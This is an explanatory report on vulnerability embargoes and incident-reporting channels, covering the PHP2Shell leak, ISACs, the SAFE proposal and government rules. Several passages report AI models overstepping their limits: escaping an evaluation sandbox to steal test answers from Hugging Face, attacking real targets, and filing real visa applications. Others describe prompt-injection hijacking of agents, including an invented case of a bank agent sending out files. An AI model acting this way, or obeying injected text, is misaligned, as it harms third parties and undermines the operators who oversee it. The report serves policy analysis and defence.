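The CVE numbers came from a Hacker News forum user who wanted to warn others to prepare. The user apologised and said they had heard the news from a contact and had not known about an embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. A label or contract couldn't have restrained someone who never saw it. The post contained no technical details and gave the wrong severity score.

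Calif deleted its video, but copies circulated. The PHP Foundation said the video sped up attempts to write exploits, though it found no working exploits among those circulating that evening.

Chainguard's decision was deliberate. Lorenc gave three reasons: his company had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, a lot was already public, and other security vendors had seen exploits in use. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that those vendors had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. Lorenc also says he notified the disclosure group immediately, but Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing.

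The early release gave Chainguard's users a head start of about six hours. During that time, anyone could compare the fixed files with the old ones to find the flaws, while the distributors that most other users depend on were still preparing their packages. Barnes argued that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing.

Barnes is probably right about this release, since the official one was only hours away. But Lorenc had some grounds for concern. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that PHP had reserved the right to publish early if details leaked or if there was evidence of active exploitation. The dispute was over what counts as exploitation and who decides. Recipients can settle both questions before an embargo begins.

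Chainguard's discovery on 16 October also suggests that, for open-source software, naming the affected product may now be enough for someone to find the flaw. According to Lorenc, the company knew only that something was coming in PHP, and it found the flaw with its own tools and a basic prompt to a leading AI model. This is one company's account, and its researchers are more skilled than most attackers.

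### PHP2Shell: emergency measures and attacks

After the leak, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, told organisations to prepare to patch immediately. CERT-EU advised those that couldn't to consider taking internet-facing applications off public networks until a fix was available. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October.

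Many operators were unprepared for the fixes even with a day's warning. They spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

Attempts to exploit the flaws had begun before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded one on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that large-scale activity began soon after the fixes came out. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thought the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. If the attackers found the flaws independently, even a perfect embargo wouldn't have stopped them.

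In late October the security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted successful attacks on decoy servers but had seen no breaches of real organisations. As far as Sanabria could tell, none of the publicly available exploits worked. By 4 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a new exploit combining several flaws was hitting servers. OffSeq, which compiles threat reports, also lists real attacks, including on Palo Alto Networks devices, though a compilation is weaker evidence than a victim's statement. In December, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

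Whittaker concluded that the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote that the process broke down at the critical moment. They are judging different things, since the technical details mostly stayed private for 71 days but the existence of the flaws became public a day early. Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The Langflow attack took a single request, so a similar leak about a flaw like that could have done far more damage.

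### Do embargoes survive AI tools?

Open-source maintainers had begun to doubt embargoes six months before PHP2Shell. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security that researchers using language models were sending his projects a flood of reports. He warned that maintainers were pasting embargoed details into AI services, whose operators might train future models on them. He also warned that if one person had found a flaw with a model, others could find it the same way. He was tempted to treat every flaw found with a model as easy to discover and to stop embargoing such flaws.

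Dahlman replied the same day that training was unlikely to be the main problem. A 14-day embargo is much shorter than the time it takes to train a large model, and even 90 days is probably too short for leaks through training to be the biggest concern. He was more worried about the tools themselves, and quoted a post about Cursor, a coding agent that could at the time read files without asking unless the user had excluded them.

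The EchoLeak vulnerability let an outsider obtain whatever Copilot had fetched from an employee's mailbox, and a vendor's mailbox may contain embargoed reports about agents. A security team that lets an agent read those reports risks exposing them to anyone who can hijack the agent. FIRST released TLP 2.0 before AI assistants were common in offices, so a sender who doesn't want assistants to read a report should say so explicitly.

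Dahlman thought that a flaw found with a small model on a home computer was much easier for others to rediscover than one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. He also doubted that dropping embargoes would help overworked maintainers, because urgent public reports interrupt other work and slow everything down.

The argument resumed in May. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed out that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into addresses, seemed to agree with Stanley. ROI AI (2026), a company in the same thread, objected that publishing reports would put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It favoured making fixes in public without revealing sensitive details. It also questioned how common duplicates were, since it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and hadn't heard of any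 duplicates.

Jacob Bachmeyer answered that projects often no longer reply to invalid AI-written reports, so silence proved little. He argued that secrecy slows repairs, and that the delay has no benefit if an attacker can find the flaw with the same tool. He saw duplicate reports as a reason to end an embargo and hurry the fix. He also suspected that ROI AI's posts were AI-generated marketing, but their point about attackers doesn't depend on who wrote them.

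The PHP2Shell case supports Stanley's argument about rediscovery. Greig reports that OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws while auditing PHP. Krazit, however, says OpenAI and Wiz verified Calif's findings, which would be weaker evidence of rediscovery. But no published account suggests that anyone learned of the flaws through an AI service's training data.

Maintainers may still have reason to use embargoes, because a short one can give distributors time to prepare packages. PHP's distributors hadn't finished that work when the news leaked. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding a secret flaw. The flaw then has an 87% chance of staying secret for 14 days but only a 49% chance of staying secret for 71 days, the time the PHP team took. If the daily chance rises to 5%, the 14-day figure falls to 49%. These daily chances are invented, but they show that easier rediscovery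 weakens long embargoes first.

### Technical controls

Software can check some of what TLP leaves to trust. In Syed and Khan's proposed system, FedTrust-CVDv2, a person approves an exact notice for a named set of recipients, with an expiry date. Before sending anything, the software checks that the text, the recipients and the evidence behind the notice still match the approval. If someone adds a recipient or changes the text, a person has to approve the notice again.

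Syed and Khan tested this on 675 constructed cases. The software accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones, each with a single deliberate fault. When they switched off the check on recipients, it accepted 25 invalid cases. Since they wrote both the rules and the cases, the result shows that the software enforces its rules, not that it would prevent real leaks. They acknowledge that recipients can still leak information they received legitimately.

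The system would have done little about PHP2Shell, because the forum user wasn't a recipient and Chainguard received the fix legitimately. The system could have stopped Calif's video only if Calif had published its videos through it. Syed and Khan use PHP2Shell as an illustration and don't claim that their design would have prevented the early attacks. More realistically, the design would stop people from sending a notice to the wrong address or quietly adding names to a list, either of which raises n without anyone deciding to.

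A vendor can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that it can trace a leaked document to its source. This may discourage deliberate leaks, but it fails when someone passes on only the essential details, as the forum user did with two CVE numbers.

Sending less information is a more reliable way to limit leaks. Most members of a large list need only a date, a mitigation or a finished package. But distributors that build their own packages need the fix itself, and a determined recipient can work out the flaw from it. With these distributors, the vendor has to rely on a short embargo and an agreement about who may end it early and on what evidence.

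## Sector bodies and government clearinghouses

An embargo works if the vendor knows which companies to tell. Nobody has a list of those companies for a popular connector, and an operator whose agent has been attacked may not know whom to tell either. Standing bodies help by collecting reports from many organisations and passing on the useful parts. Some belong to an industry and others to a government, which can also make reporting compulsory.

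*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares incident reporting systems by seven features, including who submits and receives reports, whether near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) count, whether anyone enforces the duty to report, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

### How an ISAC handles a report

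In 1998 the US government encouraged each critical industry to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. FS-ISAC, which serves banks and other financial companies, opened the following year. IT-ISAC serves technology companies.

Suppose a bank discovers that its agent has sent customer files to a stranger. The bank and the connector here are invented.

| What the bank reports | What other members read |
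|---|---|
| Our mortgage assistant in Leeds sent 212 customer files to an outside address on 3 March after reading a stranger's email. It uses version 3.2 of the connector and can open the loans archive. We attach the email and the log. | TLP:AMBER. A stranger's email made a member's AI agent send out files. The agent used version 3.2 of the connector. Two other members have seen similar emails since February. Remove the agent's permission to send email, and check the outgoing mail log for messages that no employee requested. |

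The bank submits its report to the ISAC, with or without its name. Staff remove the details that could identify the bank, in this case the city, the date, the number of files and the agent's job. Analysts then look for similar reports from other members, ask the vendor whether a fix is coming, and suggest a mitigation. The ISAC sends out the alert under a TLP label. The analysts keep the hostile email itself, which they can use to write a detection rule.

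Removing identifying details is harder when the report is about an agent, because other members need to know its set-up to judge whether the same attack would work on theirs. But the set-up can reveal which member was attacked if, for example, only one bank lets an agent open its loans archive. A reasonable compromise is to keep the details that many members share, such as the model and the connector's version, and to describe the rest generally, as "an agent that could read customer files and send email".

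ISACs are also starting to use AI to process reports. According to Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*, the health sector's centre is looking into using AI to distribute alerts faster and collate public information for its daily reports. Reports about agents need special care because they may contain a working prompt injection, which an ISAC's own agent could read and follow.

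### What members pay and what they get

FS-ISAC charges dues that rise with the size of the company. MS-ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, was free for them until its federal funding ended in September 2025, and it now charges too. Dues pay for the staff who check and edit reports, but they can deter a small charity or shop that runs a single agent, leaving it dependent on what the ISAC publishes for everyone.

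The best-known success came against conventional cyberattacks in 2012 and 2013, when attackers flooded the websites of large US banks with traffic. The banks shared details through FS-ISAC, so those hit later could prepare. This account is plausible because the attackers moved from bank to bank, but nobody can say how much worse the attacks would have been without the sharing.

IT-ISAC writes in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that people regarded ISACs as ineffective not long ago but now want to form one whenever they see a gap in sharing. This shows that the reputation of ISACs has improved, but it isn't evidence that their members suffer fewer attacks.

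### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for artificial intelligence. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan split the job among Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and a Commerce Department centre that works on AI standards. The ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably share threat information through it and brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure operators.

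Progress on the government's AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was going through the agencies and that he knew of no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. By early December there was no public sign of a launch. A private body already calls itself AI-ISAC, which adds to the risk of confusion.

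IT-ISAC argues that the new centre isn't needed. It says AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is useful because it looks at all the threats to its members together and tells them which matter most. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, the sector centres exchange information through a national council, and trusted procedures exist for passing government intelligence to them, so the government can already share what it knows about AI threats.

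IT-ISAC has an interest in not gaining a rival, but the argument holds for attackers who use AI. Flaws in AI agents are different, because one weak model may be inside products that banks, hospitals and water companies all run, and the company able to address it may belong to none of their ISACs. The practical question is whether model developers join a body that operators also belong to, and they could join IT-ISAC as easily as a new one. A new centre would be worth the delay only if it brought in developers who would otherwise stay away.

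### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The developers already have their own channel. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and potentially dangerous capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A small group like this can share working details with less risk of a leak than a list of a hundred companies. Its members also know enough to use those details. If one developer finds a wording that defeats its model, the others can test it on their own models the same day, which matters because attacks often transfer between models.

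Anonymity hardly works in such a group, though. In FS-ISAC, a report from "a bank" could come from any of many companies, but a Forum member who reads an anonymous report knows it came from one of five others and can usually guess which one.

The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws members have shared or whether any were fixed as a result. The Forum published its guidance on agent security in 2026, but it describes practices, not what members have shared. Operators get nothing directly from the agreement.

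| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Who sees it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC, IT-ISAC | Member companies | Attacks, flaws and suspicious activity | Staff, then members according to the label | Edited alerts |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Probably AI companies | Threats involving AI, including flaws in models | Other companies and federal agencies | Possibly warnings to infrastructure operators |
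| Frontier Model Forum | Its member developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | What other members share |
| SAFE (draft) | Developers, operators, tool suppliers, researchers and others | Incidents and near misses involving agents | SAFE's analysts, and the public in some cases | Recommended controls, tests and detection rules |

SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, is the only one of the four designed specifically around failures of AI agents.

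### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to take the test's answers from servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the models hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face. On 31 July, Anthropic described three models that had attacked targets during evaluations. A configuration error had left those evaluations connected to the internet, and one attack reached a real cybersecurity company.

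Unlike in EchoLeak, no outsider had hijacked these agents. But the usual channels for reporting flaws didn't cover these cases. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. The same is often true of prompt injection.

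The law also had gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 think-tank brief, says that California officials judged that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to what models do during training, evaluation and internal use.

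### What SAFE would ask of its members

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, and published its draft of SAFE on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters. SAFE is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the events that members would have to report. An AI system

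- gains access to someone else's system, or exploits it, without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

Members would also report certain near misses. Krell expects these to be the most valuable reports, since a company may have to disclose a breach, while nobody hears of an agent that probed a boundary and failed. If ten companies each saw an agent try and fail to use a password it found in a file, each would probably treat it as a curiosity. A body that received all ten reports would see the pattern and could recommend a control before an attempt succeeded.

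The draft requires companies to report regardless of intent, even if they believed their test environment was simulated. This rule would cover the Hugging Face case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case it would cover, in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

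EchoLeak, however, might never have reached SAFE, because Aim found a flaw and no known breach followed. At most it would count as a near miss. Operators therefore need both SAFE, which collects events, and the CVE system, which collects flaws.

The deadlines below assume, for illustration, that the clock starts when a company discovers an incident, in this case on Friday 2 October 2026.

| Deadline | What the company does | Date in the example |
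|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected | Friday 2 October |
| 72 hours | Tells customers whose data has credibly been exposed | Monday 5 October |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report | Thursday 8 October |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | Sunday 1 November |
| 90 days | Reports on its repairs | Thursday 31 December |

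The order is sensible because the people who can still limit the damage hear first. SAFE can wait four business days because its analysts are looking for patterns and don't need to act over the weekend.

The 30-day report could clash with coordinated disclosure. If an attacker used an unfixed flaw in another company's connector, a factual report after 30 days might reveal the flaw well before the end of the 90 days that many finders give the vendor to fix it. The draft avoids this by making publication subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. The same exception would let a company delay its report for a long time just to avoid embarrassment.

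A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help if discovery is late. Hoefer cites another Anthropic model, which sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the mistake in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Most of that delay would not have violated SAFE's timetable.

### Evidence from an agent

Ordinary server logs may show only that a trusted agent opened a file, not which sentence in which email led it to do so. SAFE would therefore have members preserve the prompts, a trace of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the software around the model can record everything the agent does, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

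The material is dangerous to keep because the prompts may include a working injection and the trace may include customers' data. A company should revoke any passwords or keys in the file before storing it. An initial report could give only the class of attack, its effect, the products involved and the permissions the agent had, while the company keeps the full trace until an analyst needs it. This follows the practice of ISACs, which send more to analysts than to members.

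The draft offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose, so lawyers may have their own reasons to keep reports short. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a company newsletter, also points out that SAFE has no independent body to hold the data, whereas in aviation NASA holds the reports instead of the regulator. The Linux Foundation's announcement says only that SAFE should operate neutrally, with no single vendor controlling its findings.

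### Who stayed outside

The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not among them. Novee Security attacked all three companies' coding agents at Black Hat that same month, and two of the three had just disclosed the incidents that prompted SAFE. Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", though the companies most likely to push back had not joined.

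OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have had their own reasons for staying out. The alliance exists partly to promote open AI models, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* responds to critics who regard such models as less safe. The three companies earn most of their AI income from closed models, and they already share information through the Frontier Model Forum. SAFE could still be useful, because operators and tool suppliers see many failures that a model's developer never hears of. Without the developers, though, SAFE could find a weakness in a model and have no member able to retrain it.

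SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. Nothing public since then indicates that the alliance has adopted it or that SAFE has received a report.

### Gold Eagle and the other US channels

The US government offers many places to send information about AI. In January, CISA (2025) published a playbook that explains how companies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative can voluntarily share information about incidents and flaws in AI systems, and what the agency does with it. Unlike many later initiatives, the playbook covers attacks on agents.

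Gold Eagle is a government programme from July 2026 for coordinating work on vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts found the government's promises for it overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch or mitigate first.

That division seems fair, because Anthropic alone has reported thousands of flaws, most with no known patch, and operators can't give them all equal attention. A central body can see which flaws several finders have reported and which ones attackers are using. It can also spare a maintainer from reading the same report five times. But ranking flaws doesn't produce the missing patches, and ranking by product and version suits prompt injection in agents as poorly as CVE records do.

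In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Soon afterwards, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents, including channels for reporting near misses to the three agencies.

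The practices define a control incident, Hoefer explains, as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past its operator's limits or oversight. If the primary cause is an adversary directing the agent, for instance through prompt injection, the event counts as a cybersecurity incident instead. The distinction helps researchers who study why models misbehave. But a company that finds customer files at an unknown address may need weeks to learn whether the agent or an attacker chose to send them. It would do better to report the effect at once and settle the cause later.

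*As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA helped write those practices but has no part in the task force. Experts told Geller that, without the agency, the group could stumble when working with infrastructure operators. By contrast, an August report had recommended making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, which would pool intelligence from several sources.

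The government is mostly focused on attacks that use AI. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that at its 12 November meeting the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. A bank whose own agent leaks its files has a different problem and could reasonably be unsure which of these bodies to tell.

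### Compulsory reporting in the EU and China

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. Within 72 hours, they must send a fuller notice covering the general nature of the flaw and what users can do. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. They submit each report through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

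The company must also tell affected users, so it cannot silently fix an exploited flaw. The rule would not have changed what happened to the agents Guan tested, since nobody had evidence of an attack on real users. EchoLeak falls outside the rule for the same reason, and perhaps also because Copilot is a hosted service. The Act mainly covers products sold in the EU, including software that customers install, and covers remote services when they are part of such a product.

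China's rule is broader. Under regulations in force since September 2021, a vendor must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw | The vendor learns of the flaw |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours |
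| Content of the first report | A warning, with general details by 72 hours | Product, version, technical characteristics, harm and extent |
| Recipients | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry |

Under the Chinese rules, finders also generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. A Chinese researcher can therefore report an unpublished flaw in an American agent to the company that makes it, but not to SAFE or an American ISAC.

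In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that a huge number of websites used, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the software. Telling the maintainers first was right by the standards of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended its cooperation with the business for six months because it thought the company had been slow to notify the ministry.

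### The risk of a central store

A government that collects reports of flaws before they are fixed becomes a target for attackers. In October 2023, while the EU was drafting its Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter warning that many agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched software. Thieves could steal the list, and the agencies could use it for spying.

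Companies and governments both risk having their vulnerability records stolen. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in 2013. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants, though the agency found no evidence that they took any. A government database gives attackers another target, and it may hold details of flaws in many vendors' products.

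Limiting reports to exploited flaws makes the store of unfixed flaws much smaller. Its size is roughly the number of flaws reported each day multiplied by the days each takes to fix. In an invented example, if vendors report 240 exploited flaws a year and fix each one in 30 days, the store holds about 20 at any time. If they had to report every flaw, and that meant 24,000 a year taking 90 days each to fix, it would hold about 5,900.

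Officials can add that attackers already know about an exploited flaw, which makes r higher in the test of whether a disclosure does more good than harm. But r may still be far from 1. A spy agency that uses a flaw against a few targets has good reason to keep it from criminals. If a thief stole the flaw from the store, attacks on those few targets could become attacks on everyone who runs the product.

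The EU also lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on to its counterparts in exceptional cases, for instance while a vendor is preparing a coordinated disclosure. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak would be about 2% with one national team and ENISA, and about 25% with all 27 national teams and ENISA. During the delay, however, the other countries' teams can't warn operators about the flaw.

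These measures do little to stop a government that wants to use the flaws itself. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the Chinese ministry's reports reach other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. In 2022, Microsoft had said that the 48-hour rule probably explained an increase in attacks by China-based groups using unknown flaws. Like the suspicion about the SharePoint leak, that inference rests largely on timing, but it is more credible because the reports reach an agency that conducts espionage.

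Western governments have the same conflict of interest in a milder form. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it is one of the three agencies to which the October practices direct reports about agents. It once kept a Windows flaw for its own use. An exploit for that flaw leaked, and attackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had not learned of that flaw from a company's good-faith report, but companies will still reasonably ask what happens to the flaws they report.

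The 2023 letter asked for a ban on using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack. Such a ban would be worth having, but outsiders could hardly check that an agency obeyed it. It is easier to verify that reports go to a civilian body with no offensive role, such as NIST or ENISA, though this only helps if the body doesn't pass on the details. The strongest protection is not to store those details at all. A 24-hour warning needs to name the product, the effect and any mitigation, which doesn't require a working exploit.

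Theft from a clearinghouse is a greater risk for AI agents than for other software. Software flaws become less useful to a thief as vendors release fixes, but working prompt injections may never be fixed. A clearinghouse that collected them would keep growing, and a thief could use the old entries as well as the new. The clearinghouse should record the class and effect of each attack and leave the attack text with the vendors and testers who need it.

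## Free-riding: why organisations take more than they report

An ISAC or a government clearinghouse can warn people only about what somebody has reported to it. Reporting takes staff time and can embarrass the company. Most of the benefit goes to other companies, which can use the warning whether or not they file reports. A company that takes such warnings and reports little in return is free-riding. Economists worked out the logic of this more than twenty years ago, but the extent of free-riding is harder to establish, because outsiders can't tell a company that hides an attack from one that hasn't had one.

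### A reporting game

Suppose two firms run agents that use the same email connector. Each month, each firm stops an attack and decides whether to tell the other. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a firm that reports loses 3 in staff time and awkward questions, and gains 1 because the other firm may reply with something useful. The other firm gains 5 because it can block the attack before it arrives.

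| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| A stays silent | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

Firm A is better off by 2 if it stays silent, whatever B does. If B reports, A gets 5 by staying silent and 3 by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 2 by reporting. The same is true for B, so both stay silent and get nothing, when both could have had 3 by reporting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

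Repetition can change the result. Suppose a firm that stays silent once never receives another report. Silence then earns 5 this month and nothing afterwards. If a firm values next month's gains at w times this month's, reporting every month is worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

which is at least 5 when w is 0.4 or more. Few companies care so little about next month, although w should also allow for the chance that the arrangement ends, for instance because the person who ran it changes jobs. The harder condition is the threat itself. B can cut A off for staying silent only if B knows that A had something to report.

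### What the economic models add

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. A firm's chance of a breach falls with its own spending, and also with the other firm's spending if the other shares what it learns. Firm 1 chooses its spending x₁ to minimise

P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

where P is its chance of a breach, L₁ is what a breach would cost it, x₂ is the other firm's spending, and θ₂ is the portion of its security knowledge, from 0 to 1, that the other firm passes on.

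Suppose first that an outside body makes the two firms share. In the simplest version of the model, a pound of shared spending protects a firm as well as a pound of its own. If each firm would spend £10 alone, and each passes on a quarter of what it learns, each spends £8 and gets the equivalent of £2 from the other. Each firm is as secure as before and pays 20% less.

In other versions, sharing changes how secure the firms are. Under one formula that Gordon and colleagues use, a firm that stands to lose 100 spends 9 when it acts alone and has a 10% chance of a breach. If its partner contributes the equivalent of 3, the firm cuts its spending to 4 and its risk falls to 5%. Under another formula, sharing leads a firm to cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its risk rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still comes out ahead because it saves more than the added risk is expected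 to cost it, but its customers may not, because the firm counts only its own losses.

If the firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. Unlike in the reporting game, sharing has no direct cost in this model. But when firm 1 shares more, firm 2 needs to spend less on its own security, so it has less to share in return.

Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry, assuming that a breach at one firm doesn't help the other. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) included it in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms that sell similar products choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares can lose customers if details of its breaches leak. Sharing can also win customers for the other firm, because buyers have more confidence in a company that learns from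 its competitors.

Under these assumptions, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, the other firm does too. Firms also share more when their products are closer substitutes, because close rivals are the most exposed to price wars, and better security and more sharing let both charge more. Customers therefore pay for part of the firms' gain. Large firms share more than small ones because they spread the benefit over more sales.

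Laube and Böhme (2017), in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, surveyed this research and concluded that firms often share less information than would be best for society, because each decides in its own interest. Both models above reach the same conclusion, though they differ on whether sharing replaces a firm's own spending or adds to it. Laube and Böhme also found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial, and that empirical tests are often missing. The models are therefore good for predicting that firms will share too little, but poor for estimating how large the shortfall is.

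### The US government's indicator programme

The best numbers on free-riding come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA has run since 2016. Companies and agencies use it to exchange indicators, which are traces of an attack that software can look for, such as a malicious server's address. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) reviews AIS every two years.

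DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) reports that only 2 of 188 participants contributed information in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018. The others only received it. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) has later figures.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
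|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Two organisations account for most of the change in the number of indicators shared after 2021. The total collapsed in 2022 when a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators left, over security concerns according to The Record. It recovered when a commercial security platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the public feed. The platform added more than 4 million indicators to each of two feeds, so without it the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

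The totals are less reliable than the counts of participants and contributors. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not trace the 2019 and 2020 totals back to source records. The 2017 and 2018 totals counted an indicator twice if it went out through two feeds.

### Other reasons for silence

The later figures suggest an explanation other than free-riding for "9 of 252". Free-riders would have good reason to stay in a service that costs nothing, but the number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. Many probably left because they weren't getting much from it. Of the 17 participants the auditors questioned for the 2020 report, 11 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to act on them. Others later complained of false alarms. The ten private participants who gave feedback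 for the 2025 report found the service useful, but the auditors had asked 135 organisations, and those that replied were probably the keenest.

Some organisations wanted to contribute but couldn't. DHS OIG found in 2022 that small agencies and companies lacked the staff and tools to put what they knew into the format AIS required, although they could send a report by email. CISA had little help to offer, since in 2018 the manager of AIS was spending a fifth of her time on the programme. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that CISA has since made agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies, partly to help agencies connect when they have technical difficulties.

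Some federal bodies were willing to share with American companies but not with the foreign members of the same feed. Fear of lawsuits also keeps some companies from sharing. The uncertain future of AIS gives organisations little reason to invest in connecting to it. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported that the law behind the programme was due to expire in September 2025, and that infrastructure associations were asking Congress in November 2026 to renew it for ten years.

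Many small firms have nothing new to report. A dentist's office that relies on commercial security software mostly sees attacks that the supplier already knows about. Nine of the 252 participants contributed. If those nine were the only ones that saw an attack new to the others that year, nobody was free-riding.

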